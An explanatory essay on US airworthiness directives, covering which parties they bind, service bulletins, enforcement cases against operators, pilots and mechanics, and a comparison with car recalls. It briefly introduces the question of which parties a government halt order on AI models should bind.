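# Whom airworthiness directives bind, how operators are made to comply, and whom an AI halt order should bind

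## What is an airworthiness directive, and who are the parties around an aircraft?

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, requiring action on aircraft or aircraft parts that share an unsafe condition. For example, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Lycoming Engines* (2026) took effect on September 14, 2026 and covers 957 piston engines on US-registered aeroplanes. Lycoming, the manufacturer, had reported metal particles in engine oil and two engine failures. Its investigation pointed to the piston pin, the short tube that joins a piston to its connecting rod. After a supplier changed its honing and tooling, some pins were made with tiny cracks and impurities in the metal. Debris from a broken pin can damage bearings and other cylinders or block the oil passages, and the FAA says the possible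 results range from engine failure to loss of control of the aeroplane.

The directive requires an oil change, a check for metal in the oil filter and screens, and replacement of the pin. Lycoming's instructions divide the affected engines by serial number into two lists, one more urgent than the other. An engine on the urgent list whose pins have more than 150 hours of service may not fly again until it has had the oil check. Every other affected engine needs the check within 5 hours of service, unless its oil was changed in the last 10. If the check finds metal, the pin must be replaced before the next flight. If the oil is clean, an engine on the urgent list whose pins have 150 hours or less needs new pins within 25 hours of service or by the time the old ones reach 150 hours, whichever comes first. An engine on the other list can wait until the cylinder is next removed or the engine is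 next overhauled. The FAA estimates the cost to operators at $2,370 an engine, or about $2.27 million in all, but says Lycoming's warranty may cover some of it.

### Findings and contents

Directives rest on part 39 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), the title that holds the FAA's rules. Section 39.3, in the text of the eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), defines them as legally enforceable rules that apply to aircraft, aircraft engines, propellers and appliances. Part 39 calls all of these "products". Under section 39.5 the FAA issues a directive when it makes two findings:

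- the product has an unsafe condition; and
- other products of the same type design are likely to have that condition already or to develop it later.

A type design is the design the FAA approves when it grants a type certificate, and every aircraft of the type must conform to it. The finding about other products makes a directive a rule for a fleet. If a hard landing bends one aircraft's landing gear, its owner must repair it, but the FAA has no grounds for a directive unless the damage exposes a weakness in the design.

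The FAA can issue a directive covering a model in which the fault has not yet been found. In August 2026 it published *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026), which applies to 471 US-registered Boeing 737 MAX jets and concerns cracks in the bear strap, a reinforcement around the forward galley door. According to CBS News' *FAA orders inspections of Boeing 737 Max jets after cracks found*, the cracks had been found in older 737s but not yet in a MAX. Boeing had extended its recommended inspections to the MAX because the two generations are similar in design and build. Read strictly, section 39.5 requires that the condition already exist in the product, so the FAA presumably considered the similar design sufficient.

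Under section 39.11, a directive can require inspections, set conditions and limitations on use, and require actions to resolve the unsafe condition. The Lycoming directive has all three. The oil check is an inspection, the ban on fitting a suspect pin to any engine works as a limitation, and the new pin is the corrective action. The Boeing directive starts with only an inspection, a one-hour visual check for earlier repairs that costs about $85 an aircraft. Depending on the result, the airline then does either repeated crack inspections, at up to $340 a round, or alternative inspections, and it must repair any crack it finds.

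Every directive also has a statement of applicability, which names the models and often the serial numbers. For the Lycoming pins, the FAA added the part number and a date range, January 7, 2021 to December 15, 2025, for the release form that came with the part. A pin counts as suspect if the form is missing or nobody can determine its date. Under section 39.15, a directive still applies to a product that has been modified. An owner who believes the modification has removed the danger must show this to the FAA and ask for an alternative method of compliance, which is an FAA-approved way of meeting a directive other than the one it prescribes. Anyone may propose an alternative, including a later deadline, but it must provide an acceptable level of safety, and nobody may use it before the FAA approves it.

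The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives* (2012), an advisory circular for owners and operators, gives examples of deadlines set in hours of service, landings, engine cycles and calendar dates, as well as the strictest, "prior to further flight". It also says that a product may not operate after the deadline has passed, correcting a belief that compliance can wait until the next routine inspection. The FAA can still issue a special flight permit for a trip to a repair facility. The Lycoming directive allows such a flight for the pin replacement if the oil check has found no metal, but not for the oil check itself.

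The FAA normally proposes a directive and takes comments before adopting it. When the danger is pressing, it can adopt the directive first and take comments afterwards, as it did with the Lycoming pins. In the most urgent cases, it can send an emergency directive directly to the registered owners.

### Service bulletins

Manufacturers often tell their customers what to do long before a directive appears, by issuing a service bulletin. The FAA (2014), in guidance for the companies that write these bulletins, defines one as a document that conveys service information, such as modifications or inspections, to owners and operators. Lycoming released *Service Bulletin No. 667* (2026), on replacing the pins, on March 10, 2026, more than five months before the FAA issued its directive. A revision, number 667A, dated two days after the original, is titled "Mandatory Service Bulletin".

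That title has no legal force of its own. *Response to Request for Interpretation of 14 C.F.R. § 135.421(b)* (Peter and Averman, 2017), a memorandum from the FAA's lawyers on this practice of Lycoming's, concluded that the word "mandatory" has no regulatory effect unless the bulletin is already part of the maintenance programme an operator has adopted, or the FAA has issued a directive or other rule that incorporates it. This is because a manufacturer that could bind the public by revising its own manuals would be making law, and the FAA has no authority to delegate its rulemaking power to a private company. Federal agencies must also generally give the public notice and a chance to comment, which manufacturers do not have to do. The FAA's *Applicability and Enforcement of Manufacturer's Data* (2019) gives the agency's inspectors the same rule, that a manufacturer's methods are not mandatory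 unless a directive or a specific regulation makes them so.

The FAA makes a bulletin compulsory by incorporating it by reference, which means citing it in a directive as part of that directive. Merely mentioning a bulletin does not make it compulsory. The Lycoming directive incorporates bulletin 667A, so the bulletin's instructions for replacing the pins are now compulsory. The directive also mentions an older Lycoming bulletin, 480F, as guidance on inspecting filters and recognising metal, but using other guidance is legal. In the Boeing case, the FAA incorporated a "requirements bulletin" of December 20, 2024 and left its companion service bulletin of the same date as guidance.

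The FAA can change a manufacturer's instructions when it incorporates them into a directive, and if the two conflict, the operator must follow the directive. The FAA added a 5-hour deadline for Lycoming's oil check and dropped Lycoming's instruction to send certain parts back to the factory. In the Boeing directive, the FAA counted the inspection intervals from September 10, 2026, when the directive took effect, instead of from the date of Boeing's bulletin. Boeing had also told airlines to contact it for repair instructions, but the directive requires the FAA, or a Boeing unit authorised by the FAA, to approve the repair method.

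The other way a bulletin can bind is through a maintenance programme, and the requirements differ for commercial and private operators. The FAA's *N 8900.410* (2017), a notice to its staff, explains that airlines and charter operators of larger aircraft need a continuous maintenance programme, while operators of charter aircraft with nine or fewer passenger seats must at least follow the manufacturer's recommended one. Private owners mostly need to follow only an inspection programme. On Peter and Averman's reading, a small charter operator that adopts the manufacturer's programme must carry out the maintenance bulletins that it contained on the day of adoption. Later bulletins bind only if the operator agreed to follow the programme as it changes.

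These limits came up in 2015, when a private owner, a Mr Siilats, wanted a special flight permit to bring his Eclipse 500, a small jet, from the Dominican Republic to the United States. By his account, the FAA's Miami office told him that he first had to comply with five outstanding bulletins, most of which the manufacturer had called mandatory. One of them would have required him to replace fire-extinguisher parts after about 40 percent of their approved life. The FAA's lawyers disagreed with the Miami office in *Whether Maintenance Service Bulletins Referenced in a Current Inspection Program* (2015), because Mr Siilats had adopted his inspection programme in January 2008, before the bulletins were issued between 2010 and 2015, and because the bulletins concerned repairs and upgrades, which an inspection programme does not make compulsory.

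But the lawyers did not tell him to ignore bulletins. An owner who finds a defect must have it fixed before the aircraft flies, and following the manufacturer's bulletin may well be the quickest acceptable way to fix it. Similarly, Peter and Averman write that when an engine has stopped suddenly or its propeller has hit something, the operator may not be bound to follow Lycoming's bulletin, but the FAA would not accept doing nothing.

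### The parties around an aircraft

The design approval holder is the company that holds the FAA's approval for a design, and is usually the manufacturer. An aeroplane can have several, since different companies may hold the approvals for the airframe, the engine and a later modification. The design approval holder writes the service bulletins and must itself report faults to the FAA.

The owner is the person or company that holds title to the aircraft and normally registers it. A lessor is an owner that rents its aircraft out, such as a leasing company that buys a jet for an airline to fly. An emergency directive goes to the registered owner, which can be a lessor that may have little to do with daily flying. The FAA warns that the operator of a leased aircraft may therefore not know about the directive.

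Under the FAA's definition, an operator is anyone who uses an aircraft for air navigation, or causes or authorises its use, with or without legal control of it as owner or lessee. An airline is therefore an operator even though its employees do the flying, and a private pilot who owns a small aeroplane is both owner and operator. The operator is the party that breaks the law by using a product that does not meet a directive.

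Mechanics, who hold FAA certificates, do the physical work. A mechanic who carries out a directive must record it in the maintenance records. A mechanic who performs an annual or 100-hour inspection must also determine whether the aircraft complies with all applicable directives, even if the customer did not ask. A repair station is a maintenance business with its own FAA certificate, and an owner can choose among them. The lawyers who answered Mr Siilats advised him that he could take his jet to another authorised shop if the manufacturer would do the work only exactly as its own bulletins specified.

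FAA inspectors check that operators and maintenance businesses follow the rules. The FAA assigns each airline or other certificated operator a principal inspector. An operator that wants to use an alternative method of compliance sends its proposal to that inspector, who may add comments before forwarding it to the manager of the FAA office named in the directive. Only the manager can approve it. Owners without a principal inspector, including most private owners, send their proposals directly to the manager.

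### The parties around an AI model

AI models also involve several parties, and it is unsettled which of them a halt order should bind. A halt order is a government order to stop running a model or giving access to it. The question became practical in June 2026, when the US government issued an order against two models made by the company Anthropic. The developer is the company that trains an AI model. The cloud host is the company whose data centres run the model, for itself or for others. The deployer is a business or public body that uses the model in its own work or product. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

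## Why does the duty fall on whoever operates the aircraft and not on its manufacturer?

An airworthiness directive binds the operator because section 39.7, the rule that enforces it, applies to anyone "who operates a product" that does not meet an applicable directive. Designing, building or selling that product does not violate the section, although the manufacturer has separate duties under other rules.

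### The wording of the rule

"Anyone" covers airlines and private pilots, and would cover Boeing if it flew one of its own jets without complying with a directive by the deadline. "Operates" ties the violation to the use of the product. An owner who leaves a non-compliant aeroplane unrepaired in a hangar does not violate the section, however long it stays there.

Most individual parts do not count as "products". In the preamble to its 2002 rewrite of part 39, the FAA explained that it does not issue directives against such parts on their own, because an uninstalled part does not create an unsafe condition. If a part is at fault, the directive applies to the products that contain it. The Lycoming directive, for example, applies to engines, although the fault is in their piston pins.

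"Does not meet" is in the present tense, so compliance depends on the product's condition when somebody operates it. The section has no exception for an operator who wrongly believed the mechanics had finished the work.

Under section 39.9, unchanged since 2002, an operator violates section 39.7 again on each flight if a directive's requirements "have not been met". If an airliner makes five flights a day for ten days after a missed deadline, that is 50 violations, each of which can carry a fine. Counting violations by flight suits a rule about operators, since a manufacturer usually sells an aircraft once and makes none of those flights.

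Before 2002, the rule was also a ban on operating. The old section 39.3 of the FAA's part 39 began "No person may operate a product to which an airworthiness directive applies", and the only exception was for operating it in accordance with the directive.

When the FAA proposed the rewrite in 2001, it titled the new section "Who must comply with airworthiness directives?" and answered that anyone operating a covered product must. A commenter objected that the title did not fit everything in the section. While considering this, the FAA noticed that the old section 39.3 stated only the legal effect of failing to comply, not who must comply. Other regulations, including those for mechanics, airlines and repair stations, determine who may do the maintenance a directive requires. The FAA therefore changed the title to "What is the legal effect of failing to comply with an airworthiness directive?"

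Section 39.7 makes it unlawful to fly an aircraft that does not meet the directive, so an operator that wants to keep flying it has to arrange the work. The section does not itself order anyone to repair the aircraft. The directive does list required actions, but the FAA said in 2002 that its past enforcement cases had cited section 39.3 and not the directive.

### The statute behind part 39

The FAA's power to issue directives comes from section 44701 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *General requirements*. Under it, the FAA must promote safe flight by setting minimum standards for the design, construction and performance of aircraft, and by making rules for inspecting, servicing and overhauling them. When the FAA makes these rules, it must consider airlines' duty to provide service with "the highest possible degree of safety in the public interest".

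Section 44711(a)(5) of the U.S. Code, under *Prohibitions and exemption*, prohibits operating an aircraft in air commerce in violation of an FAA regulation issued under section 44701, and an airworthiness directive is such a regulation. The prohibition goes back to the Federal Aviation Act of 1958.

But paragraph (a)(7) prohibits companies that hold production or design organisation certificates from violating the regulations that relate to them, so Congress gave the FAA the means to regulate manufacturers too. Neither section requires the FAA to aim its directives at operators; the FAA chose to do so in part 39.

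Airlines also have a duty under section 44713 of the U.S. Code (*Inspection and maintenance*) to carry out the inspections, repairs and maintenance that the FAA's regulations and orders require for equipment used in air transportation, or to have someone else do so. This duty is closer to an order to do the work than section 39.7 is. It presumably does not apply to an aircraft that the airline has withdrawn from service, since it covers equipment in use.

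### The continuing duty

Suppose an operator does everything a directive requires, and two years later a mechanic changes the same part of the aircraft during routine maintenance. The FAA and parts of the industry long disputed whether the next flight violates section 39.7.

A review team that had studied how airlines comply with directives worried that inspectors could treat any small departure from a directive as a violation, even one caused by wear. Its example was a duct clamp that had rotated out of the required position, presumably because of repeated landings. The team recommended that the FAA clarify that compliance is "an action required of the operator", and that a strict comparison of the aircraft with the configuration in the directive does not necessarily determine whether the operator complied.

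The recommendation went to the Airworthiness Directive Implementation Aviation Rulemaking Committee (AD ARC), which brought together FAA staff and industry representatives. One of its working groups included members from Boeing and the Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA), a trade body for maintenance businesses. The AD ARC's *Summary Sheet* (2011) records that the working group split.

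The minority relied on the words "have not been met" in section 39.9. It argued that once an operator had fixed the unsafe condition, the requirements had been met, and sections 39.7 and 39.9 no longer applied. An operator that later undid the fix would instead violate section 43.13(b), an ordinary rule on the quality of maintenance. To support this, the minority cited several websites for learners of English on the present perfect tense. It suggested reading "not" as "never", so that section 39.9 would apply only to someone who had never done the work in the time allowed.

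The majority thought this relied too heavily on a verb tense. In their view, the directive's requirements "have not been met" when somebody operates a product that once complied but no longer does. The required configuration must therefore be in place on every later flight, and each flight without it is a separate violation.

The FAA staff's internal response supported the majority with an example. If the duty ended once the work was done, an operator could install a required modification, record that it had complied, and immediately remove the modification without violating section 39.7. The staff also said the review team's worry about clamps had no basis in practice, because the enforcement history contained no case of an aircraft merely drifting out of the required configuration. If an operator was not responsible for such a fault, the FAA would close the case with no action or, at most,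 administrative action.

The minority had an answer to the example, since removing the modification would still violate section 43.13(b). I think the more important disagreement was over the burden of proof. Under the minority's approach, an operator could change the modified area, and the FAA would have to show that the change had brought the danger back. As the FAA reads section 39.7, the operator must keep the required configuration or get an alternative approved first.

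The staff thought this was important because operators and local inspectors often do not know the technical reasons for a directive's details. They pointed to American Airlines, which had twice assured the FAA that its MD-80 jets complied with a wiring directive, but inspectors found missing clamps and wire bundles chafing against other surfaces. The staff presumed that American had thought its departures from the directive were minor.

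Industry members and the FAA also disagreed about "terminating actions". A directive may let an operator either inspect a part every 1,000 flight hours or end those inspections by replacing the part. Industry members believed that an operator who had replaced the part could return to its normal programme, with inspections every 2,500 hours, for example, because "terminate" means "end". The FAA replied that replacement ends the repeated inspections but not the duty to keep the aircraft in its new configuration. Industry members accepted that the operator could not restore the old, unsafe configuration, so in practice the two sides differed mostly over who had to approve later maintenance.

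The working group voted, with one member dissenting, not to ask for a change to part 39, and asked the FAA's lawyers for a formal opinion. The FAA (2011) sided with the majority in its proposed interpretation of April 2011. It read section 39.7 as a requirement on operation, so an operator may return to normal maintenance only if that maintenance does not change the required configuration.

The FAA also relied on a 1965 amendment. Before then, it could issue a directive only for an unsafe condition related to a design feature. The amendment extended directives to any unsafe condition, "whether resulting from maintenance, design, defect, or otherwise". The FAA argued that if poor maintenance caused the danger, letting operators go back to the same maintenance afterwards would defeat the purpose of a directive.

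This is a good argument for directives about maintenance, but it is less clearly relevant when a sound part has replaced a defective one. The FAA also overstated its case when it wrote that only a continuing duty would give section 39.7 any meaning, because on the minority's reading the section would still prohibit flying before the work was complete. The plain argument from the present tense of "does not meet" is better.

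The FAA took five years to finish its interpretation. The final version, *Airworthiness Directives Legal Interpretation* (2016), states that operators have "an ongoing obligation" to maintain a modification that a directive requires. It partly accommodates the industry's concerns. Standard maintenance that leaves the modification unchanged needs no special approval, and the FAA may allow a return to ordinary maintenance rules in a particular directive. The FAA also stressed that the terms of each directive determine what operators must do.

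ARSA was not satisfied, and in *New AD Legal Interpretation Draws Ire from Maintenance Industry* it compared an aircraft modified under a directive with a new one built with the same improvement. The two may have the same design, but only the older one remains subject to part 39 in addition to the ordinary maintenance and operating rules. ARSA saw no reason for the difference, since both aircraft must conform to their approved design and be safe to fly.

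The FAA answered that it issues a directive only after the ordinary rules have failed to prevent an unsafe condition in the affected products. That explains why the older aircraft needed a directive, but not fully why two identical aircraft need different rules afterwards. To make the difference matter less, the working group had suggested that manufacturers write maintenance instructions for each required modification and that the directive accept them. A mechanic following the manual would then be unlikely to undo the modification by accident.

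### Reasons in the FAA's own documents

This dispute was about how long the operator's duty lasts. Nobody in the working group proposed giving the duty to the manufacturer instead, and in its rulemaking documents and interpretations the FAA mostly assumes that the duty belongs to the operator. But some of the reasons the FAA gives there for other decisions also support giving the duty to the operator.

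The most general reason is the purpose of part 39. According to the FAA, directives exist to ensure that products are free of identified unsafe conditions when someone operates them, not merely to get particular tasks done. A ban on operating follows naturally from this purpose, but the same purpose could also support a duty on the manufacturer, for example to supply parts.

Some operators used to claim that a directive did not apply to them because they had altered the area of the aircraft that it addressed. The FAA called this legally incorrect in 2002, and said that it cannot tell whether an alteration has removed the danger until the operator shows that it has. In 2011 it added that it lacks the resources to determine how every product has been modified, and that an alteration can make the danger worse. Under the final interpretation, an operator needs approval for an alternative even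 if it has already removed the component that the directive addresses, because the replacement might have the same fault.

One commenter on the 2002 rule worried that this would let the FAA leave difficult problems to owners. The commenter wrote that some alterations are so complex that local FAA staff and mechanics cannot reliably assess them, and wanted the FAA to cover known alterations in the directive itself. The FAA replied that the requirement was not new, and that it would approve an alteration as an alternative method of compliance if the operator could show that the alteration made the aircraft safe. In reply to a different comment, the FAA said that directives had become so complex partly because of attempts to address every variation.

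I find the FAA's reason convincing but limited. A manufacturer knows its original design, and a company that designed a later modification knows that modification, but neither necessarily knows what is installed on a particular aircraft today. The operator can find out because it has the aircraft and its records. It is therefore the right party to report the aircraft's condition, but not always the best able to design a solution.

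As another reason, the FAA staff who advised the AD ARC said that treating every flight as a violation creates "a strong incentive for operators to comply". This explains how the rule works once it binds operators, but it is a weak reason for choosing them, because the threat of fines could also pressure a manufacturer.

### Other reasons for binding the operator

The remaining reasons are inferences from how aviation works, and the FAA has not offered them as its grounds for the rule.

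The operator controls whether the aircraft flies. A manufacturer can warn its customers, but it cannot normally ground their aircraft. If the aim is to stop dangerous flights, this is probably the best reason to put the duty on the operator. It is a weaker reason for making the operator responsible for the repair, because the operator may depend on the manufacturer for parts and instructions. If an owner needs new piston pins and none are available by the deadline, the aircraft stays on the ground unless the FAA approves a later date or another solution, even though the owner has done nothing wrong.

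The manufacturer has usually sold the aircraft and has no general right to take it back or board it to make repairs. A law ordering the manufacturer to fix every aircraft would therefore still depend on the owners' cooperation. But the law can require a manufacturer to provide and pay for repairs after a sale, as it does in US car recalls.

The 1965 amendment suggests another reason. It allowed directives to address dangers that come from maintenance, such as the way airlines secure wiring. The manufacturer may have had no part in the faulty work, and ordering a design change would not necessarily stop it.

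Some manufacturers no longer exist. In April 2011, for example, the FAA was proposing a directive for the Ercoupe, a small aeroplane from the 1940s, and it referred owners for the service documents to Univair, a Colorado company that was not the original manufacturer. A duty that rested only on the original manufacturer could have disappeared with that company while the aeroplanes went on flying, whereas an aircraft in use always has an operator.

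Other manufacturers are foreign, but this is a weaker reason, because a foreign company can have duties to the aviation authority of its own country, which aviation law calls the state of design. Since 2018, the U.S. Code has allowed the FAA to accept a directive from such an authority if the two countries have a suitable safety agreement, the FAA considers the other country's certification system equally safe, and the foreign authority takes public comments. The FAA can also issue its own directive. In both cases the US rule applies to the operator, so the FAA does not have to pursue a company abroad.

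Finally, a ban on flight can prevent accidents even if nobody repairs anything. If the manufacturer is slow, the parts are late or the owner cannot afford the work, the aircraft has to stay on the ground once the deadline passes. Under a duty to repair, the product stays in use during such delays. The ban works only if operators know about it and obey it, and it does not reduce the risk before the deadline, while the FAA still allows flights. Grounding an aircraft can also be very expensive.

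### Car recalls and who pays

US law does almost the reverse for cars, placing the duty on the manufacturer. Under 49 U.S.C. 30118 to 30120, a car manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the owners and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator. It must then, at no charge, repair the car, replace it or refund the price less depreciation. The regulator can order a recall if the manufacturer does not start one. The right to a free remedy generally lasts 15 years from the car's first sale.

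Federal recall law places no matching duty on private owners. They don't have to bring their cars in, and they may generally keep driving even if the manufacturer has advised them to stop. But dealers may not sell a new car under recall, and large rental companies may not rent out a recalled car, until it has been repaired.

So the sale of a product is not a decisive reason to bind its user instead of its manufacturer. Nor is the manufacturer's location abroad, since US car law treats a company that imports cars for resale as a manufacturer. The real difference is that an unrepaired car can lawfully stay on the road, while an aircraft that has missed a directive's deadline cannot lawfully fly, except on permitted trips to a repair facility.

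It may also be reasonable to expect more of an airline than of a private driver, because an airline has maintenance staff, detailed records and an assigned FAA inspector, while most drivers have none of these. This does not explain the whole contrast, however, because directives bind the owner of a small private aeroplane too.

Repair rates for car recalls and airworthiness directives are hard to compare. Car manufacturers must report how many recalled vehicles they have remedied, but the FAA says it cannot determine the modification status of every aircraft. The rates would also mean different things, because an unrepaired aircraft does not violate its directive while it stays on the ground, whereas a recalled car counts as unrepaired even if nobody drives it. A directive could therefore have a low repair rate and still be working as intended, if all the unrepaired aircraft had stopped flying.

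The law requires a car manufacturer to pay for the remedy, but Part 39 has no rule about payment. An aircraft operator therefore normally has to pay for the work if it wants to fly, unless a warranty, a contract or the manufacturer's goodwill covers the bill. A lease may divide the cost between the owner and the airline.

A duty to stop using a product and a duty to pay for its repair are separate, so a law could impose the first on the operator and the second on the manufacturer. Part 39 imposes only the first. The owner of a ten-year-old car can have a defective engine part replaced for free, but the owner of an aeroplane with one of Lycoming's suspect pins has to rely on the warranty to cover the work.

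## When several people share an aircraft, who answers for a missed directive?

An aircraft can have an owner, a lessee, a pilot and a repair shop, and each may think a directive was somebody else's job. Paragraph (a) of eCFR's *§ 91.403 General* makes the owner or operator "primarily responsible for maintaining that aircraft in an airworthy condition", which expressly includes compliance with part 39.

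The owner or operator is primarily, but not solely, responsible for a missed directive. A mechanic or pilot can violate a different rule over the same directive, and the FAA may penalise them as well as the owner. But an owner or operator cannot avoid responsibility by showing that somebody else also failed.

The FAA's 2005 decision *In the Matter of Ace Pilot Training* concerned a flight school that took its roughly eight aircraft to a repair station, Piedmont Hawthorne. An FAA inspector found that Ace had flown three of them past directives' deadlines. On a Mooney, lubrication of the flight-control and landing-gear bearings and a test of the ignition switch came due 2.2 flying hours after the annual inspection, but Ace flew it for 47.6 hours past that point. Ace also flew two Pipers more than 34 hours past the deadline for replacing their oil cooler hoses.

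Ace blamed the repair station, and the administrative law judge who first heard the case mostly agreed. He found one violation, over the Mooney's bearings, because the repair station's maintenance director had warned Ace's owner about that deadline. He dismissed the rest because Ace had not known it was about to miss the other deadlines. The FAA appealed to its Administrator, who heads the agency and decides such appeals. She held Ace responsible for every missed deadline and set the penalty at $8,000, although the FAA had asked for $30,000.

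She reasoned that Ace had a duty "independent of the repair station's responsibility" to know when each directive was due and to get the work done. The repair station may not have done anything wrong, because no directive was overdue when it released each aircraft after the annual inspection. Ace complained that the FAA had taken no action against the repair station. The Administrator replied that the FAA chooses whom to prosecute, and that such choices are presumptively immune from review. So the operator and the repair station can both be liable, but the operator cannot insist that the FAA pursue both.

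An owner cannot avoid FAA penalties by delegating maintenance to another company. In accident lawsuits, however, courts in some states let an owner delegate maintenance and so potentially avoid liability, according to Shackelford's *Administrator assesses civil penalty against flight school*, a law firm's comment on the case.

### Owners who rely on a mechanic

Private owners have the same duty as flight schools. In the FAA's *In the Matter of Ronald Haydon Whitley* (2009), the owner of a Cessna 185 floatplane had declined, because of the cost, to repair a badly corroded engine mount and a cracked exhaust. In October 2004 the FAA gave him a special flight permit for one trip from Hagerstown, Maryland, to Warrenton, Virginia. A mechanic inspected the aircraft and certified it as safe for the trip. At the end of December, Whitley flew it on to Fredericksburg, about 23 nautical miles away, without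 a new permit. The maintenance records showed no compliance with three directives, including one that required a yearly check of the seat rails for cracks.

Whitley argued that he had relied on the mechanic's certificate. The Administrator rejected this because the certificate covered only the first flight and the permit had expired. Whitley had not testified, so there was also no evidence that he had relied on it. He also called the three directives "non-safety related", but every directive by definition concerns safety. He had to pay $3,700 for violating section 39.7 and three other rules.

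It is harder to say what should happen if a mechanic signs for a directive without doing the work. In the Ace case, the repair station wrote that it had "checked" all directives on one of the Pipers. The Administrator did not decide whether Ace could rely on that statement, because the aircraft was already 8.53 hours past the deadline when it arrived at the shop.

FAA's *In the Matter of American Air Network, Inc* (2008) comes closer to an answer. American, a charter company, argued that it had reasonably believed a wiring modification had ended the yearly inspections a directive required. The Administrator replied that the reasonableness of this belief "is not the issue", and that what mattered was whether anyone had modified the wiring. On this view, an owner misled by a mechanic still breaks the law by flying. But American had no signed record of the modification, so the Administrator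 did not have to decide whether the same is true of an owner who has one.

In practice, the FAA might not penalise such an owner, given what its staff told the AD ARC about faults an operator is not responsible for.

### Pilots

Section 91.7(a) prohibits anyone from operating an aircraft that is not airworthy. The FAA considers an aircraft airworthy only if it conforms to its approved design and all applicable directives and is in condition for safe operation. A pilot who flies with a missed directive therefore violates section 91.7(a) even if the aircraft is safe to fly.

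Section 91.7(b) makes the pilot in command responsible for determining whether the aircraft is in condition for safe flight. Whitley, who was also the pilot, argued that this meant only he could decide whether his Cessna was safe for the trip. The Administrator disagreed, because the paragraph gives pilots a duty not to fly unsafe aircraft but does not let them overrule FAA inspectors and mechanics.

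The FAA charged Whitley as the owner and operator, not as the pilot, so its own Administrator decided his appeal. An individual the FAA penalises as a pilot can instead appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency.

Hired pilots often depend on what the owner tells them, but the NTSB accepts this as a defence only in narrow circumstances. In *Hardwick v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Judge Higginbotham (2026) applied the NTSB's test to a case about registration rather than a directive. Glen Hardwick flew a Cessna Citation from Texas to Kansas and back for its owner, who had told him the aircraft had "paperwork issues". Hardwick saw that somebody had altered the tail number with tape. FAA inspectors in Kansas gave him a written notice of two violations, but he flew home the same day without reading it. The FAA suspended his licence for 150 days for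 violating section 91.7(a) and the registration rules, and the NTSB and the appeals court upheld the suspension.

Under the NTSB's test, a pilot may rely on somebody else only if:

- the task is the other person's responsibility;
- the pilot has no independent duty to check the information, or no ability to; and
- the pilot has no reason to question the other person's work.

Hardwick failed on every point. An airline captain would probably pass if the airline's mechanics had signed for a wiring directive and nothing seemed wrong, because the captain cannot inspect the wiring. A private pilot who has the logbooks would find it harder to pass. Shackelford's *NTSB affirms pilots duty to inspect aircraft logbooks following maintenance* reports that the NTSB expects pilots to check the logbooks after maintenance.

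An owner can be held responsible even when the pilot is at fault. In a 1996 case that the FAA cited against American, an unidentified pilot flew a Cessna 182 dangerously close to a National Guard helicopter. The owner, Fenner, was not on board, but the Administrator held that he had operated the aircraft because he had given the pilot permission to use it, and a federal appeals court affirmed the decision. The outcome depended on the FAA's broad definition of "operate", which includes authorising a flight, though this case did not involve a directive either.

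### Lessors, lessees and managers

The same definition decided the American Air Network case. American managed more than 30 aircraft, and in November 2000 it took on a Hawker 125 business jet owned by Jeffrey Borer, the president of Xtrajet. Under their contract, American tracked the maintenance and Xtrajet paid for it. A directive required a yearly inspection of the jet's battery cables unless somebody had rerouted the wiring. FAA inspectors found no record of rerouting or of any inspection after August 1995.

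American said it had never flown the jet and that the flights seemed to have been for Borer's own business. The FAA did not have to prove who had flown it. Under the contract, every flight went through American's dispatch office in St. Louis, so American had authorised the flights and was an operator. Xtrajet's promise to pay for maintenance did not help American. The $49,000 penalty covered 18 counts, only one of which concerned the directive. Most of the others were for overdue inspections and overhauls.

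The FAA had cited the wrong rule for the missed directive. Section 39.7 dates from July 2002, but the jet last flew under American's management on January 1 of that year. The Administrator reversed the finding under section 39.7 but kept the penalty, because the same facts violated section 91.7(a).

American had a management contract, but a lease would probably work similarly. A lessee that flies the aircraft is an operator. The lessor is an owner under section 91.403(a), and it may also be an operator if it authorises the flights, as Fenner did. Neither case settles whether a leasing company that only collects rent would answer for a missed directive. The lease can determine who pays for the work, but the American case suggests that it cannot relieve the operator of its duty to the FAA.

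### Airlines that contract out maintenance

Airlines have a more specific rule. Section 121.363, in eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, makes an airline primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft. The airline may hire another company to do the maintenance, but this "does not relieve" it of that responsibility. If the contractor misses a directive and the airline flies the aircraft, the airline violates section 39.7 and also fails in its duty under section 121.363.

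Under section 121.368, which the FAA added in 2015, the airline must be "directly in charge" of its contractors' scheduled maintenance and of any essential work that could endanger the aircraft if they did it badly. Work under a directive would usually qualify. The airline's representative does not have to watch the mechanics constantly, but must be available when they need instructions or a decision. The airline must also send the FAA an updated monthly list of its contractors, their addresses and the type of work they do.

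Under section 121.368, the contractor itself must follow the airline's maintenance manual and may do this work only under the airline's supervision and control. The airline would therefore find it hard to argue that it could not have known what its contractor was doing, and the contractor could not easily excuse bad work by saying that the airline was in charge.

eCFR's *§ 135.413 Responsibility for airworthiness* also makes charter operators primarily responsible. Those with a continuous maintenance programme, which is mandatory for operators of larger aircraft, must ensure that any contractor follows the operator's manual and the FAA's rules. This duty has much the same effect as the words "does not relieve", which § 135.413 does not include.

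### Mechanics and repair stations

A repair station that never operates the aircraft does not violate section 39.7, but it can violate the FAA's maintenance rules, particularly section 43.13. In 2018, for example, an administrative law judge upheld a 180-day suspension of a mechanic's certificate under that section, over a nose strut repair and wing flap damage that the mechanic had left unrepaired. The mechanic appealed to the full NTSB.

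That case did not involve a directive, but mechanics can also be liable when one is missed. In 1996 the FAA's Administrator ruled against a mechanic named Kilrain, who had returned an aircraft to service although it did not meet a directive. A federal appeals court denied a petition to review the decision. In another case, before the NTSB, mechanics had signed off an aircraft's 100-hour and annual inspections, and an FAA inspector examined it after only three more hours of flight. The alleged defects included an unmet directive, a worn rudder bearing and badly corroded flap fittings.

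An operator remains liable even when a mechanic is also liable. If a mechanic wrongly approves an aircraft and its owner then flies it with a missed directive, the mechanic has violated a maintenance rule and the owner has violated section 39.7.

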